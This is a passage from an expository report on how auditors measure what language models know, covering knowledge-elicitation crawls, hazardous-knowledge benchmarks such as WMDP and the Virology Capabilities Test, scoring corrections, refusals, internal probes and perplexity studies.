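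This rule detects when a way of asking has stopped producing many new items, which can happen long before the model has stated everything it can. The growth condition also becomes harder to meet as the list gets longer. A search that held 5,000 items would stop after a turn with 49 new ones, even if that turn contained no repeats.

### How much an exhausted search had missed

Yang and colleagues tried every strategy on Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. They expressed each yield as a multiple of what the smallest tree found, averaged over the three subjects:

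| Strategy | Yield |
|---|---|
| "What else?" | 0.28 |
| Self-review | 0.32 |
| 3 experts | 1.42 |
| 10 experts | 2.87 |
| 20 experts | 4.19 |
| Tree with 4 subtopics | 1.00 |
| Tree with 9 subtopics | 2.15 |
| Tree with 25 subtopics | 5.98 |

Plain questioning levelled off after finding less than a twentieth of what the largest tree found in the same model. An auditor who had asked only "What else?" would have seen new answers dwindle and might have concluded that the list was nearly complete. Asking the model to look for its own gaps barely helped. The panel of 20 experts did better on a small budget, but the largest tree overtook it as the budget grew.

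The yields of the three trees are almost exactly proportional to their numbers of subtopics, at 0.24 or 0.25 per subtopic. Each subtopic therefore produced nearly as much as "What else?" had produced for the whole subject. This suggests that a line of questioning produces a roughly fixed number of statements however broad its topic is, and that the point when it stops producing them reveals little about the model. There is also no sign that 25 subtopics were enough to exhaust the model's knowledge.

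### Recall as a share of pooled finds

The researchers next ran the 25-subtopic tree on three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They pooled the accepted statements from all three, removed duplicates, and defined each model's recall as its share of the pool.

| Model | Recall | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 27.3% | 81.2% |
| 70B | 36.9% | 89.0% |
| 405B | 39.0% | 87.7% |

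Recall here is the share of the three models' pooled statements that the search found in one model, not the share of that model's own knowledge. Adding a fourth model with new statements to the pool would lower all three figures, even though the original models had not changed.

The three shares add up to 103%, so the models' statements hardly overlapped. Three versions of Llama probably have much more knowledge of deep learning in common than that. The filter may have missed duplicates that were worded differently, especially as its instructions were to treat two statements as distinct if one is more detailed. Alternatively, each search may have sampled only a small part of the model's knowledge. Missed duplicates would inflate the tree strategy's count, because separate searches of neighbouring subtopics can return the same fact. But about 95% of the largest tree's statements would have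 to be repeats to reduce its count to that of "What else?", so the main result probably stands.

Because the models' statements overlap so little, each model's recall is close to its share of all the statements, and the procedure may limit how many statements a model returns as much as the model's knowledge does. On deep learning, the 70B and 405B models returned 4,351 and 4,353 statements before filtering. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models have more extractable knowledge, with diminishing returns above 70B. It is plausible that larger models have more, but the small difference between the two larger models may only show that their searches ended at about the same length.

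The paper's "accuracy" is the share of distinct statements that passed the final check. DeepSeek-V3.1's instructions require a statement to be true, but it had no outside sources to consult, so the figure mainly measures whether statements are relevant and specific. Machine-learning researchers reviewed 96 statements and accepted 47 of the 48 that DeepSeek-V3.1 had accepted and nine of the 48 it had rejected. They found no factual errors in the 56 statements they accepted, but classed 11 of them as niche and plausible rather than confirmed.

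The lay summary of *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* presents the method as a practical tool for auditing AI systems before deployment. In the paper, Yang and colleagues more carefully note that their measurements depend on the procedure and that an automatic judge can't replace expert verification when the stakes are high.

### Following one line of questions

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) uses follow-up questions to test how well a model's knowledge holds up as questions become more specialized, which a long list doesn't show. When the model answers correctly, the program picks a concept from the answer and asks a harder question about it. It bases each question on a fact from Wikipedia for the first six levels, and from professional or research literature after that. A wrong answer ends that line of questioning, and the program divides the 30 questions at each level among the remaining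 lines.

The share of lines that survive to a given level is the product of the accuracies up to that level. If a model gets 80% right at the first level and 50% at each of the next two, the share falls from 80% to 40% and then 20%. The test stops once the share drops below 20%.

Sheppert ran it on five unnamed commercial models and four subjects: medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Accuracy was 92–100% on common knowledge, 52–84% at textbook level and 17–77% at professional level. One model answered 62% of professional-level questions correctly in quantum computing but 20% in medicine, so auditors can't infer a model's depth in one subject from its depth in another.

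The test is better suited to choosing a reliable assistant than to finding dangerous knowledge. Because errors accumulate, only four of the 20 runs went beyond professional level. A model could get textbook details wrong and still hold specialist facts that the program never reached.

### What models volunteer

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Sheppert measured how much of a subject's documented facts a model states when someone simply asks for everything. BeQu, the benchmark that Giordano and Razniewski introduced in *Beyond Questions*, does this for 10,000 subjects with Wikipedia articles. In September and October 2026, they ran 20 models on 500 of these subjects. A separate model checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web documents, and the researchers combined precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score:

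F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The score is high only if both parts are high. These are five of the results, including the top three and the lowest:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

No model's output included more than 35% of the reference facts. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some reference facts from the web were noisy or off topic, and the checking model sometimes counted a match only when the wording was nearly the same. Even so, the output probably left out much of the models' knowledge. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro direct questions, the models recalled roughly two thirds or more of the facts tested, although those facts came only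 from Wikipedia.

Much of the variation in recall seems to come from how readily models state facts. Claude Opus 4.6 stated 17% of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning setting and 31% at its highest. Its average output rose from 11 triples per subject to 23, and the number of subjects for which it returned an empty list fell from 90 of 500 to 15. In a separate test of successive OpenAI models, F1 rose from 0.165 for GPT-5 to 0.417 for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.234 for GPT-5.2. These swings came from changes in recall, and OpenAI's models are unlikely to have gained and then lost so much knowledge within two versions.

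GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list more often for people (32 of 100) than for any other kind of subject (at most 16 of 100). Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training taught it to withhold information about people. If so, such training can leave a gap in an inventory even when the prompt is a neutral request for facts and the model never openly refuses.

Scientific concepts, by contrast, had the second-highest F1 of the ten kinds of subject in that comparison for all three models. This supports the view that GPT-4.1's inventory contained so little science because of how the crawl chose its subjects. An auditor who asks about scientific subjects directly should get more science than the crawl did.

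The researchers also questioned the models on 100 things that don't exist, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

### Crawls on a chosen subject

Until recently, running a crawl meant working with research code. GPTKB Studio, which Giordano and colleagues presented in November 2026, lets people run one from a web browser. The user chooses the model, subject, seed and language, and can limit the number of entries, depth, time and cost. The user can also edit the prompt, which Studio stores with the results. The finished inventory has a page for each entry and records every decision to merge names, so a second auditor could check how the first auditor's list was produced.

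Users can tell whether a crawl is failing by watching its queue of names. The queue should grow and then empty. If it keeps growing and the log fills with near-identical names, the crawl is failing. The largest run covered Germany, starting from Berlin, and used Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model. It ended by itself after 6.3 days, with 223,237 triples and 29,423 entries.

An empty queue means only that the answers contained no further names to follow within the subject. The model may still have more to state, as it may when a crawl stops under Yang and colleagues' rule. Models also differ greatly in how much they write about each name. In short trials on ancient Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B gave about 10 triples per entry and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave about 106. As with the earlier crawls, the output is only a lower bound on what the model can state, and Studio doesn't check whether the triples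 are true.

Studio uses GPTKB 2.0's method for deciding whether two names mean the same thing, but made more mistakes in tests. One of the researchers judged a sample of decisions without knowing which model or setting had produced them. Of 61 merges, 78% were correct after weighting. Of 55 names that Studio had treated as new, 82% had no match among the entries it had considered. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues found that 98% of merges were correct when the names were identical and 91% when they differed. Studio's tests used a smaller model for these decisions, which may explain part of the difference. Names within one subject may also be easier to confuse. For example, one faulty merge put "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", under Shamash, a particular sun god.

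A cautious setting allows merges only between very similar names. It raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but it also increased the Babylon inventory from 662 entries to 1,104, many of them duplicates. An auditor would probably prefer this setting, because duplicates only add to reviewers' work, while a wrong merge corrupts the record of the model's output.

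## Fixed question sets on hazardous subjects

A crawl leaves the auditor with thousands of statements that someone still has to check. A fixed question set avoids most of this work because experts write the questions and agree on the answers before any testing. It also lets an auditor compare models on the same material. But the auditor learns only about the items on the list, and on hazardous subjects the experts usually leave out the items that matter most.

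### WMDP and its proxy questions

In early 2024, most tests of hazardous knowledge were private and covered only a few narrow scenarios. Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, to give outside researchers a test they could use. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics, technical consultants and industry partners. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

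The test's questions cover proxy information, to avoid spreading dangerous facts. Li and colleagues describe this as information that correlates with hazardous knowledge, is close to it or is a component of it. Similarly, an examiner who wasn't allowed to ask how to build a violin could still learn something about a person's knowledge of violin making by asking about wood, glue and varnish.

Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the question set against US export-control rules.

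The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test to check whether the proxy worked. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the proxy, because it comes from one model and both sets of questions came from the same project in the same format.

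The launch post lists 4,157 questions, while the published paper and a November 2026 revision list 3,668. According to the project's change notes, the team removed the other 489 in April 2024. It cut some cybersecurity questions because they were too long to run conveniently. It also cut some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, crediting people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help. The notes don't give a number for each reason. Scores from the first weeks after the launch therefore come from a slightly different test.

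### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score *p* is then

p = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

and solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

k = (p − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions reduces a score of 70% to 60%, and a score of 25% to zero. The correction lowers low scores the most. Yi-34B, one of the open models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 75.3% in biology and 49.7% in cybersecurity, which become 67% and 33%.

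The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is rarely true. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would score about 50%. The formula would then give one third as the share of answers the model knew, although it only partly knew each one. The formula also cannot correct for clues in the wording of the options.

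### Right answers without the question

WMDP has many such clues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of the biology questions. When they showed three models only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%. After the correction for guessing, those scores would imply that the models knew 33–40% of the answers, even though they had not been shown the questions.

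Leaked answers probably don't explain this. The best of the three was Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

Without seeing the question, all three models chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. Independent guessing would have led to this on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 aside as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868. On those 868, the three models' accuracy without the question falls to between 27% and 34%, judging from the published figures. Other models might still find clues that these three missed.

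The researchers had also trained models of their own, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered material on dual-use biology. Two of these models scored as follows when they could see the questions:

| Training text | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model appears to know 37% of the answers on the full test but only 24% on the remaining questions. An auditor who used the full test would have overstated the model's knowledge by about half.

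A model that answers from the options alone may still be using relevant knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer correctly from what it knows. The tool flags a question only if models answer correctly from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one.

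O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that WMDP's shortcut questions test both hazardous knowledge and exam technique. Filtering lowered accuracy on these questions by more than 16 percentage points, which should not have happened if the questions tested only exam technique. But the filtered model still got 57% of them right, far above chance, so clues in the options probably helped it too.

One remedy is to hide the options from the model. In the researchers' second version of the test, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, adjusts for length and picks the highest. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, although they had scored somewhat above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions.

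In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained some of the filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the tests. If so, training can raise a model's score without teaching it anything true.

### Tests of laboratory knowledge

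WMDP mostly tests what someone could learn by reading. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, focuses on practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 questions, and several leading models outscored most of the experts. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that the questions were designed to cover knowledge that matters for competent work and is hard to find on the web. AI developers share the test through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

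A version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of which need no picture. In its recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. A model guessing at random would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so guessing hardly affects the result.

The format has the opposite fault, because it gives no credit for partial knowledge. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole question right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A model that judges 77% of statements correctly will score 21%. A model can therefore score about 50% while making few mistakes on individual statements.

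SecureBio has developed or run several related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers more routine work. Both use the same all-or-nothing scoring. In World-Class Biology, models write answers to research problems, and judges mark the answers against an expert's rubric.

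The AI company Reflection ran all four tests on its first open model, Beam, and on 12 other open models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these results for questions without pictures:

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |
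| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The expert figures differ in kind between tests. For the pathogen and molecular biology tests, the reference score is higher than the median expert's, and the experts answered only questions suited to their specialities. The models had to answer every question, so their lead is probably larger than it appears in the table.

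Closed models score in a similar range on the virology test. TakeOverBench gives 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that OpenAI model. The test has changed and some evaluators leave out the pictures, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.

### Refusals and lost answers

Refusals can affect these scores far more than a change of version. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in the pathogen and molecular biology tests. If a model refused 90% of the questions and answered 60% of the rest correctly, its raw score would be 6%, well below the expert reference.

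Evaluators can instead report accuracy on the questions that a model did answer. But two models may refuse different questions, so these scores may come from different tests. A better solution is to obtain a version of the model without refusal training, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

Reflection reported refusals separately for World-Class Biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, but counted them as wrong answers on the other three tests. Beam refuses many openly dangerous requests, including 65% of those that a model should refuse under SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. It refuses far fewer of the World-Class Biology questions because they are ordinary questions about advanced science.

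Small technical faults in a test can be mistaken for a model's ignorance. The instructions for Reflection's tests showed models where to put their answers with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection corrected this for every model. An evaluator who saw only the uncorrected totals would have underestimated what those models knew.

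### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates them. WMDP's biology section was already partly saturated by early 2024, since two of the three open models that Li and colleagues used for unlearning scored about 75%. The newer tests leave more room for higher scores, but they can no longer be used to tell whether a model knows as much as an expert, which is what many people wanted to learn from them. All 13 open models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, where the lowest score was 48.3%.

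The test also does little to rank them. The top five scored between 60% and 61%, and because the test has only 100 questions, choosing different ones could easily move a score by five points. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions or the strict scoring, in which case the highest achievable score is below 100%.

High scores have also lost some of their influence on decisions. Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test, yet Reflection rated its biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material addition to the existing threat, partly because comparable open models already had about as much of this knowledge. That is a fair argument about a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the others, knowledge can keep rising across the field without any one release appearing to matter.

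Test writers can respond with harder questions, as in World-Class Biology. Harder questions measure rarer knowledge, which isn't necessarily more dangerous, so a much harder test may be no better at indicating the risk of misuse.

### Interpreting a score

A high score is good evidence that a model has knowledge related to the hazard, if the evaluator has dealt with guessing and shortcuts. It doesn't show that the model has any particular dangerous item, because the questions exclude those by design. Inferring hazardous knowledge from the score depends on how closely the proxy tracks that knowledge, and the best published check of this for WMDP is on Zephyr-7B. Whether the knowledge would help someone in a laboratory is a separate question that needs trials with people.

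A low score is harder to interpret, since it could result from ignorance, refusal, strict scoring or a lost answer. Evaluators can rule out some of these causes. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered model did badly because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training. They trained it on nearly 99,000 examples from other subjects, and its score rose by only two points, as did the unfiltered model's. The filtered model therefore most likely did badly because it didn't know the tested material.

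A test result applies only to the questions asked and the format used. It is weaker evidence that knowledge is absent if the developer used the test's sources to decide what to remove. Li and colleagues built their biology material for unlearning from the papers behind the WMDP questions, and O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's keywords from the same papers. Either method could lower the score more than it lowers knowledge of related subjects that the questions don't cover.

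An auditor could test for this with new questions from people who had not seen the material used to remove the knowledge, and would have to keep the answers private. If the model failed those too, the auditor would have good reason to think it also lacked knowledge the original test didn't cover. The auditor would still rely on the proxy for the most dangerous items, which screening had removed from the public questions.

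## Measuring knowledge from probabilities and internal states

Refusals, strict scoring and formatting errors can lower a model's score on a question set without changing what the model knows. Some methods avoid much of this problem by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or the activity inside its network, instead of its written answers. Nearly all published work of this kind concerns ordinary facts, such as who wrote a book.

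### Filling in the blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the best-known early test. Each fact became a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model ranked about 21,000 words by how likely each was to fill the gap, and counted as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first. Every answer was a single token, because longer answers would have required extra technical choices that could affect the results.

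BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, was the strongest model overall. On the largest set, about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32% of the time. Much of that score may have required no knowledge of the subject, since always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of".

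A wrong top answer was not good evidence that the model lacked the fact. The right word was among BERT-large's top ten predictions about 60% of the time. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, but its answer counted as wrong because Florence, the right answer, came second.

Scores also depended on the wording of the test sentences. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence by hand for each relation, and treated their scores as a lower bound because they found that other wordings worked better or worse. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) changed the sentences by adding "not" or by putting a misleading word such as "Talk?" in front. Its subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, suggests the kind of answers this could produce. Other researchers raised the scores by searching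 automatically for better sentences. But the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that such a search may fit the sentences to the pattern of answers in the test, which would raise the score without revealing more knowledge.

LAMA is now mainly of historical interest. It suits models like BERT, which fill gaps in the middle of a text. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), it can underestimate what newer models recall, because they generate text from left to right.

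### Examples in place of instructions

*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how wording can leak part of an answer. In earlier work on the positions people held, "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y". The first wording implicitly rules out jobs that nobody is elected to, such as professor.

Their solution was to leave out the sentence. To test whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they give it a list, "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model has to infer from the pairs that the numbers are years of birth. The full test uses 50 pairs, because some models needed many examples before their scores settled. They then compare the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of 99 wrong ones, taken from other facts with the same relation. The model counts as knowing the fact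 if the right answer is the most probable of the hundred, which would happen by chance 1% of the time.

The researchers compared this method with written sentences on four models and 12 relations. They also checked whether the right answer appeared when the model simply continued the text:

| Method | Right answer appears in the continuation | Right answer ranks first of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences found by software | 32% | 50% |
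| Sentences written by people | 45% | 71% |
| Lists of examples | 61% | 78% |

The measured knowledge of the same models therefore ranges from a third to more than three quarters of the facts, depending on how researchers ask and score.

The examples need to be accurate. In a test with 200 Nobel laureates, replacing 40 of them with made-up people hardly affected the probabilities the model assigned to the other laureates' birth years, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong years lowered those probabilities sharply. An auditor using this method would need a set of verified facts of the same kind before testing a new fact.

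Wu and colleagues then tested 49 open models on 20,000 facts. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but they missed some facts that the smaller ones got right. The largest Llama 2 model missed about 20% of the facts that the smallest got right. Some of the smaller model's successes may have been lucky guesses at common answers. Even so, an auditor can't safely assume that a larger model has every fact found in a smaller one from the same family.

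Nearly all the models scored lower after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces the knowledge that can be extracted. But chat models may just be worse at continuing bare lists, which would fit Du and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning leaves stored facts largely where they were. If so, fine-tuning can distort this measure too, even though the model never has to agree to answer a question.

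Success on such a list is also narrow evidence of knowledge. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has linked Germany to Berlin the same way it links France to Paris. As the researchers point out, this doesn't show that the model knows the relation is called "capital".

### How a probe works

Probabilities are still part of a model's output. A probe uses the activity in the layers that come before the output. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can train a probe to predict from those numbers whether an answer is correct:

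1. They collect pairs of questions and answers and label each answer right or wrong.
2. They run each pair through the model and record the list of numbers, *h*, from one layer.
3. They fit a simple formula that turns the list into a probability that the answer is right.
4. They test the formula on questions that they did not use for fitting it.

In the most common kind of probe, the formula is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

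Training sets the weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and the constant *b*. This is a linear probe, because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results before converting the total to a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers often train a separate probe for each layer and keep the one that does best on another set of questions.

What a probe detects depends on its training examples. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, found hidden knowledge in three models and considered two ways its probe could have been trained badly. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model will often assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to measure probability instead of truth. If researchers use whatever right and wrong answers the model gives, most of the right ones will come from questions it can answer, and the probe may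 learn to recognize familiar questions. The researchers therefore chose questions that the model normally answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model gave to the same question when its answers were sampled more randomly.

### Whether the probe has learned the answer itself

A probe is also a trained model, so its success may come from what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied probes that labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on random labels. Each word kept one label throughout, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe could do well on these labels only by memorizing which word had which label. The researchers called the difference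 between the two scores selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three did almost equally well on the real labels, but the larger network could also memorize nearly all of the random ones. Its high score on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe gives better evidence, although it also memorized many of the random labels.

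*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized this control, arguing that random labels produce a trivial task unlike real language, and proposed altering the model's internal activity instead of the labels. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports that the two checks later turned out to be almost equivalent. It also describes a simpler comparison, training the probe on a randomized version of the model. Even that version contains a significant amount of usable information, so a probe on the real model has to do clearly better to show that the model learned anything.

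Random-label controls are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, presents them as a baseline for probes. They work best when they are designed to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning could help it reach the right answer. States early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have succeeded by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

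A probe that predicts a model's mistakes on factual questions might only be detecting that a question is hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by training one probe on the model's own internal activity and another on the activity of a different model. If both predict the first model's mistakes equally well, they probably rely on something the models share, such as the difficulty of the question. On questions where the models' results differed, the probe trained on the model's own activity did better on factual tasks but not on mathematical reasoning. This supports using probes to study a particular model's factual knowledge.

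*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also gives evidence against treating a probe as a truth detector. It found that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it has stored. When a strong but misleading association produces a wrong answer, the internal process can look almost the same as for a right one. A model that answers that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus may be making this kind of error.

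Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model doesn't use, so a probe can show that a model encodes a fact without showing that the fact affects what the model writes. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed the information a probe had found, and the model's performance did not always drop much.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* gives the most careful comparison so far between what a model encodes and what its output reveals. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a question by how well it ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

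K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs

Suppose a question has two correct answers, which may be two names for the same thing, and three incorrect ones. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. If the correct answer ranks higher in five of them, K is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5 on average, and K is 1 only if every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

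This definition works with any method of scoring answers, so it puts internal and external measures on the same scale. The question about the Volvo B58 had two correct and four incorrect answers, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of producing each answer ordered three pairs correctly (K = 0.375). Ranking by the model's judgement of each answer ordered five correctly (0.625), and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

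The roughly 1,700 questions covered people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the Wikidata answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model then labeled every answer right or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated that over 99% of all labels were accurate.

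They compared the probe with three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judged the answer correct when asked. The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, as 0.70 is to 0.50, for example. The lead was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, so the average is a poor guide to other models.

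The probe, a linear formula, can't have learned the test answers in training, because the researchers kept those facts out of its training set. But it may have learned to recognize style as well as truth, which might explain some of its lead. The right answers in its training set matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were generated at a very random setting that could have produced odder phrasing.

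### Right answers that the model never gave

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of questions, according to the paper's introduction. A stricter count later in the paper gives 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. It includes only questions for which the model never produced a correct answer and gave the Wikidata answer a probability below 1%. The finding holds under both counts, but 7.2% is the safer figure to quote.

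"Never" here means not once in 1,000 attempts. An answer a model gives once in 1,000 tries on average would be missing from a sample of that size about 37% of the time, so some of these answers might appear in a larger sample. The probe's perfect ranking is also limited, because the right name was compared only with the wrong names the model had produced, and not with the billions of other people a given person might have married.

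The probe was also much less reliable at choosing answers. Taking the sampled answer it scored highest gave the right answer to 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. At least one sampled answer was right on 44.3% of questions, so the probe's choice was wrong nearly half the time when a right answer was available.

The three models were small, with between seven and nine billion weights, and the researchers used only one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better question might have brought out some of the hidden answers. More recent work suggests that the problem also affects larger models. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion weights on trivia questions. They found that many wrong answers were failures of recall and that the models could often recognize correct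 answers they didn't produce. Larger models made fewer errors, but a small hint could correct about the same share of errors at every size, except in the three weakest models.

### Perplexity and toxic compounds

One study has applied a measure of this kind to a subject close to the concerns of a safety audit. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (2025) compares how well language models predict the chemical structures of toxic and non-toxic compounds. Its measure is perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

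perplexity = [P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-adjusted probability in *Inside-Out*.

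The study tested 12 open-weight models on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic compounds. Every model had lower perplexity on the toxic compounds. The abstract describes this as a bias in the models' core knowledge and a vulnerability across open models, and suggests it may come from patterns in the training data.

The result is consistent, but low perplexity may show only that a text appeared often in the model's training data. People write about toxic compounds in regulations, safety documents and news reports, so the training data may mention them more often than harmless ones. Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT did better on facts whose answers appeared often in its training text. Some structures may also be easier to predict because they are simple or resemble many others. A fairer comparison would match toxic and harmless compounds for frequency of mention, length and complexity,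 but the abstract doesn't mention any such matching.

Familiarity can make a wrong answer much more predictable than the right one. On the Volvo question, the length-adjusted probability of the wrong answer, "BMW", was 0.873, a perplexity of about 1.1. For the right answer, "Volvo Buses", it was about 0.001, a perplexity of roughly 1,000. To test knowledge, researchers need to compare a true statement with false ones that are about equally familiar, such as "Austria's capital is Vienna" with "Austria's capital is Budapest". Measuring perplexity on a compound's structure doesn't involve this comparison, and it doesn't test whether the model knows anything about what the compound does.

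The study counted a compound as toxic if it fell under GHS08, an international "health hazard" category that covers long-term dangers such as cancer. Many ordinary industrial products carry this label, and a separate symbol marks the most severe acute poisons. So even if the models know more about the toxic group, that is little evidence about whether they could help someone cause mass harm.

### Limits for an audit

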